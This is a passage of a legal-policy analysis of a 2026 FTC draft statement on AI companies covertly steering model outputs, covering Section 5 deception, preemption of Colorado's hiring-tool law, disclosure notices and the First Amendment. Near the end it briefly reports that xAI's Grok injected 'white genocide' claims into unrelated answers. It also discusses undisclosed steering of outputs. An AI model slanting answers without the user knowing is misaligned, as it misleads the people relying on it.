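In that example, the landlords would be complaining about the company's advertising rather than any particular score. Moriarty stresses this distinction. The FTC's legal analysis applies to what companies claim about their models, not what the models write, although some of the agency's language reads like a threat to sue over what chatbots tell people about politics.

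A chatbot's one-sided answer about tax policy does not by itself violate Section 5, the part of the FTC Act that bans deception. A company might violate it by advertising a chatbot as neutral after instructing it to favor one side. On this reading, a company may give its chatbot any political slant, as long as it doesn't lead customers to expect otherwise.

The FTC's earlier AI cases fit this pattern. It acted against DoNotPay, for example, over claims that the company's chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The draft goes further by treating the sale of AI systems in general as an implied promise of accuracy. A company that never mentions neutrality could therefore still face a deception claim unless it discloses its other objectives. This brings the FTC closer to judging a model's outputs, since it would have to compare them with what the company supposedly promised.

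### Hallucinations, safety measures and disclosure

AI models often produce unintended false statements, known as hallucinations. The FTC attributes these to the limits of technology and resources, and does not consider them a violation by themselves. But a company could still deceive customers by understating how often its model hallucinates. The FTC also exempts measures that block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, even though these change what a model will produce.

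A company can steer its model toward other goals if it tells users. According to Arnold & Porter's second analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. The company cannot bury it in the terms of service, or show it once and then run advertisements that leave the opposite impression. The further the system departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

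The FTC offers little guidance on the wording. It gives the example of a clear notice that a system's outputs "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". Steptoe thinks a company could satisfy both the FTC and Colorado by stating prominently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. Arnold & Porter is unsure whether a milder notice, that outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law, would be enough. Few companies would want to advertise a product in Steptoe's terms, but the milder notice is probably riskier, because the FTC wants companies to make clear that they are putting other objectives ahead of the ones users expect.

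### The preemption passage

The order had told the FTC to explain preemption, but the FTC says little about it. It concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law", then describes state law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC writes that a state law "that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" is "obviously" in conflict with Section 5, whose purpose is to protect consumers from deception. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes both sentences as the core of the FTC's position.

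The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of natural gas companies displaced a Michigan law on the securities they issued. Moriarty takes the citation as a sign that the FTC is relying on obstacle preemption. Impossibility preemption would be hard to argue because the draft itself provides a disclosure route.

The words "to the extent" also leave open the main question, which is whether any particular state law conflicts with federal law. They mean that a state law gives way if it conflicts, which is true of every state law. The FTC describes Colorado's law as putting pressure on developers, but its preemption sentence concerns laws that require deception. The agency does not explain how that pressure amounts to a requirement to deceive.

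The FTC (2026) was less careful in its press release, where it wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output, and then that "such a law" is impliedly preempted to the extent of a conflict. A reader could easily conclude that the FTC had declared Colorado's law invalid. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the FTC did not respond when a reporter asked which state or city laws it believed violated federal law.

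## Objections to the FTC's proposal and its status since July 2026

The FTC had received 40 comments on its proposed statement by July 26, 2026, five days before the deadline. Civil rights and digital rights groups mostly wanted it to drop the proposal. EPIC urged the agency to rescind it (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the agency to withdraw it, as did Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) called the draft "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law regulation of AI".

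Two other commenters were more sympathetic, but both asked for major revisions and neither accepted the FTC's preemption argument. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to regulation, agreed with the FTC that one national AI policy might serve consumers better than a patchwork of state laws. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021 and commented in a personal capacity, wrote that the FTC had identified a genuine consumer protection concern (*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, 2026).

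### An adjusted hiring tool in Colorado

Suppose a developer sells employers a tool that scores job applicants on their likely job performance. The developer finds that women score six points lower than men on average, largely because the tool penalizes career breaks. Under Colorado's replacement law, the developer could share liability if an employer uses the tool as intended and the result violates state discrimination law. The developer therefore removes the penalty for career breaks. The FTC's theory applies only if this change deceives someone.

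Removing career breaks may not make the tool less accurate. If they are a poor guide to job performance, the tool predicts performance better without them. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center faults the FTC for assuming that any effort to remove bias reduces accuracy. But some efforts do, and the FTC's theory depends on them. If career breaks slightly improved the tool's predictions, for example, removing them would make it slightly less accurate.

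Even then, the employer must have expected something different. EPIC and the ACLU argue that reasonable customers expect companies to obey the law, including discrimination law. EPIC cites a July 2026 poll in which 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measured what people want the law to require, which isn't necessarily what buyers believe about a product. An employer in Colorado probably expects a hiring tool to comply with Colorado law. An employer in Texas who receives the same scores might not expect the tool to follow Colorado law, and would have a reasonable complaint if the developer had advertised the most accurate predictions available.

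The developer could avoid that complaint by prominently telling both employers that it removed a factor to reduce the risk of discrimination and that this made the scores slightly less accurate. Colorado's law does not forbid such a notice. The law already requires developers to document their tools' limitations for the companies that use them, although a line in a manual may not be prominent enough for the FTC. Sayyed explains that deception comes from a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, not from its design choice. The developer can therefore obey both laws. ICLE also knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

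That leaves obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests the best available argument for it. The FTC could argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely because it pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. For example, a developer might retrain the whole model to narrow the gap between men's and women's scores, shifting thousands of scores by small amounts that the developer could not easily explain to an employer.

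This argument is only weakly connected to anything Congress decided. In *Geier*, federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment, and the state lawsuit would have taken that choice away. Section 5 only requires the developer not to mislead its customers, and an honest notice meets that requirement. Sayyed argues that the burden of writing the notice is not enough for obstacle preemption. A state law would conflict with Section 5 if it required companies to alter scores and forbade them to tell customers, but ICLE points out that the FTC did not identify any state law requiring deception.

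Obstacle preemption is also an awkward argument for Chairman Ferguson. According to Moriarty, he called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

### Section 5 and state consumer law

Five months before the FTC published its draft, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) pointed out that courts have generally let the FTC Act and state consumer law operate together. Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, noted that Congress deliberately wrote Section 5 in general terms. Because the section contains no specific instruction about AI that a state law could contradict, Jung expected courts to reject it as a basis for conflict preemption.

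ICLE found no decision holding that the FTC Act leaves states no room to regulate advertising or marketing. It cites *California v. ARC America* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law did not displace separate state antitrust remedies. It also cites *Jones v. Google* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed state claims to proceed alongside the federal children's online privacy law, which the FTC enforces. Neither case involved Section 5's ban on deception, but both make it harder to argue that a general federal consumer law implicitly excludes the states.

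The FTC relied on *Schneidewind*, the 1988 gas pipeline case, but that case involved a very different statute. The Natural Gas Act gave a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates and facilities, including ways to examine how pipeline companies raised money, which Michigan also tried to regulate. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out, Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI systems.

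Other decisions support a narrower claim, that the FTC can prohibit conduct that state law permits. Sayyed cites *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), in which the Seventh Circuit let the FTC find a violation of Section 5 even if Illinois law permitted the company's conduct. In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC rule that banned certain remedies for creditors, although state law allowed them. In both cases, companies could obey federal and state law by forgoing what state law merely permitted.

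These decisions establish that obeying state law is no defense to a deception charge. Sayyed wants the FTC to delete its preemption analysis and state only this rule. ICLE thinks the FTC may have meant little more than that, and even the three digital rights groups, which want the whole draft withdrawn, accept the rule. A statement limited to this rule would leave Colorado's law fully in force.

### Why a policy statement adds little

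Finalizing the statement would do little to strengthen the preemption argument in court. Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), judges weigh an agency's opinion on preemption by how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is, and the FTC devoted only a few sentences to the question. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they also would not defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite what they call a close precedent, the FCC's failed attempt to enforce a policy statement. The FCC adopted a statement of principles for an open internet in 2005, and in 2008 it ruled that Comcast had violated federal policy by interfering with file-sharing. The D.C. Circuit threw out the ruling in 2010, writing that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy". The precedent is close on preemption, where the FTC also lacks a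 clear grant of power, but less relevant to an ordinary deception case, which Section 5 already authorizes the FTC to bring.

Jung and Sayyed both think the FTC would need a formal rule to bind the industry and preempt state law. Jung estimates that making one could easily take several years. The FTC would have to publish an advance notice and then a proposal, take comments on both, analyze the rule's effects and probably hold hearings on disputed facts. It would also have to show that the deceptive practice is widespread.

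The three digital rights groups doubt that even a rule would work, because Congress authorized the FTC to define deceptive practices but not to set national standards for AI outputs. The rule's content would also matter, because if it only required companies to disclose their adjustments, they could still comply with both the rule and Colorado's law.

A weak preemption theory may still be useful to companies. Arnold & Porter expects some to welcome a federal argument against state AI laws, but warns that they face uncertainty until a court tests it. A developer that ignores Colorado's law because of the FTC's theory risks having a judge reject it.

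### Implied promises and *International Harvester*

*International Harvester*, a 1984 FTC decision, also poses a problem for the commission's deception theory. The case concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel from their tanks. The FTC's staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, so the company deceived buyers by not mentioning the danger. The commissioners rejected this argument, writing that treating such "pure omissions" as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They relied instead on the separate ban on unfair practices, because the fuel had injured people.

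Moriarty argues that the FTC's draft depends on a similarly broad theory. The FTC infers that a company promises undistorted answers by selling an AI system, and then treats the company's silence about its other objectives as deceptive. The FTC could reply that some AI companies advertise accuracy. That is a good answer about those companies, but it does not justify assuming that every company selling an AI system has made the same promise.

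Sayyed doubts that most of the advertising goes that far. The FTC quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers puffery, meaning vague praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. When an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from an advertisement, the FTC needs evidence, such as a consumer survey, that people take the advertisement to make that claim, but it offered no survey. Sayyed also objects that the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is a single news story about an employee's remarks.

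ICLE adds that the major AI companies tell users to expect mistakes. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently. These warnings would help a company accused of promising perfection, but they are less relevant to the FTC's complaint, because users who know that answers may contain mistakes have not been told that a company altered them on purpose.

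If courts accepted the FTC's theory, it could reach well beyond political bias. Moriarty suggests that users might also expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or to use their personal information only for the purpose for which they provided it. A company that did otherwise would have to disclose this clearly. A future FTC could use the same reasoning to regulate AI companies much more aggressively, although Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome" policy.

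EPIC argues that the ban on unfair practices, which the FTC's draft leaves aside, supports the states. It says a biased screening tool can keep people from getting jobs or housing, they usually cannot avoid it, and the harm outweighs any benefit. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to test a facial recognition system whose errors especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The hiring-tool developer could therefore also face a Section 5 claim if it did not correct the bias, although the current commission seems unlikely to bring one.

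### Whether an unsteered model exists

The FTC's test depends on whether a company deliberately made a model's output worse, which requires a baseline for comparison. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no neutral version exists. In its first stage of training, a language model learns statistical patterns in a huge collection of text. In the strictest technical sense, it is accurate at this point if it reproduces those patterns well, whether or not the text was true. It is also not very useful yet, because it may not reliably answer questions or stop writing when it should.

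Developers then train the model further, in a step called post-training, to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Often, people compare answers and developers train the model toward the ones those people prefer. Every developer has to decide what counts as a good answer, so removing all the steering would also remove much of what makes the model useful. ZwillGen similarly objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

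However, the FTC may not need an unsteered model. It could compare a company's description of its product with the instructions the company gave the product, or test the same model before and after a change. This would work fairly well for the hiring tool, because the developer could check both sets of scores against applicants' later job performance, as long as the employers' performance ratings were not biased. It would work poorly for a chatbot's advice about a marriage, because reasonable people disagree about which answer is best.

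The FTC's theory is therefore easiest to apply to scoring tools and hardest to apply to chatbots answering political questions, which feature prominently in its draft. Colorado's replacement law mainly concerns scoring tools, and excludes AI systems that their makers do not intend for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law seems unlikely to pressure a company to slant a chatbot's account of history.

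Sayyed recommends limiting the theory to claims the FTC can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to or avoided data the company said it would not use. This limit would address most of the technical objection but would also remove most of the FTC's campaign against ideological bias.

### The First Amendment

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how to arrange them. It also said the government may not interfere with those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views. ICLE, the ACLU and the three digital rights groups argue that AI developers make similar editorial choices when they decide what a model learns and how it answers. On this view, the FTC cannot punish a company for having a chatbot that leans left.

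The digital rights groups compare the draft to a policy declaring that newspapers implicitly promise to report the truth, and requiring any paper with an undisclosed political slant to change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They argue that most people would see such a policy as censorship, even if an agency called it consumer protection.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI training deserves the same protection. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice made by a language model still expresses the views of a person with free speech rights. ICLE thinks AI developers easily qualify for protection, while Sayyed considers the question open.

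According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Even critics of the draft accept that principle. The digital rights groups approve of earlier FTC cases about a weapons scanner and a tool for detecting AI-written text, because the companies had made specific claims that the FTC could test. The reply is much weaker if the only supposed promise comes from selling a chatbot. A company that had said nothing about neutrality would then have to change its chatbot's answers or publish a disclaimer.

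The disclaimer raises another free speech issue. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". That probably covers a notice that a hiring tool ignores career breaks, but not a notice that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy, since the company may sincerely disagree with that description. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this problem by letting companies describe their objectives accurately in their own words.

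Commenters also object that the FTC seems concerned with only one political side. Its examples include "equity" and "left-wing ideology". It also exempts some safety refusals without explaining why they do not mislead users. The digital rights groups point to xAI's chatbot Grok, which once brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They write that the FTC has never investigated or acted against xAI over such episodes. A company facing an FTC lawsuit could use that contrast to argue that the agency was punishing it for its viewpoint.

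Moriarty recalls that Ferguson himself dissented when the FTC referred a complaint against Snapchat's parent company to the Justice Department. Ferguson wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The FTC has not released the complaint, but around the same time several states accused the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its chatbot. Without the complaint, readers cannot tell whether Ferguson has changed his mind or sees a real difference between the cases.

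The ACLU distinguishes chatbots' speech from tools that help decide whom to hire. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court treated employment discrimination as illegal commercial activity rather than protected speech. The ACLU therefore argues that states can regulate hiring tools even though the FTC cannot regulate a chatbot's political speech. If a state forced a company to change protected speech, the company could challenge the law under the First Amendment without relying on the FTC Act.

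### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

The FTC gave no date for a final version when it released the draft in July 2026, and there was no public sign of one by early December, four months after the comment period closed. Trump's order set no separate deadline for finalizing the draft.

The FTC does not need a final statement to sue a company under Section 5 on the same theory of deception. The digital rights groups worry that companies may change their models just to avoid the cost of an investigation, in which case no judge would review the theory.

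A dispute over Colorado's replacement law, due to take effect in January 2027, could give a court reason to consider preemption.
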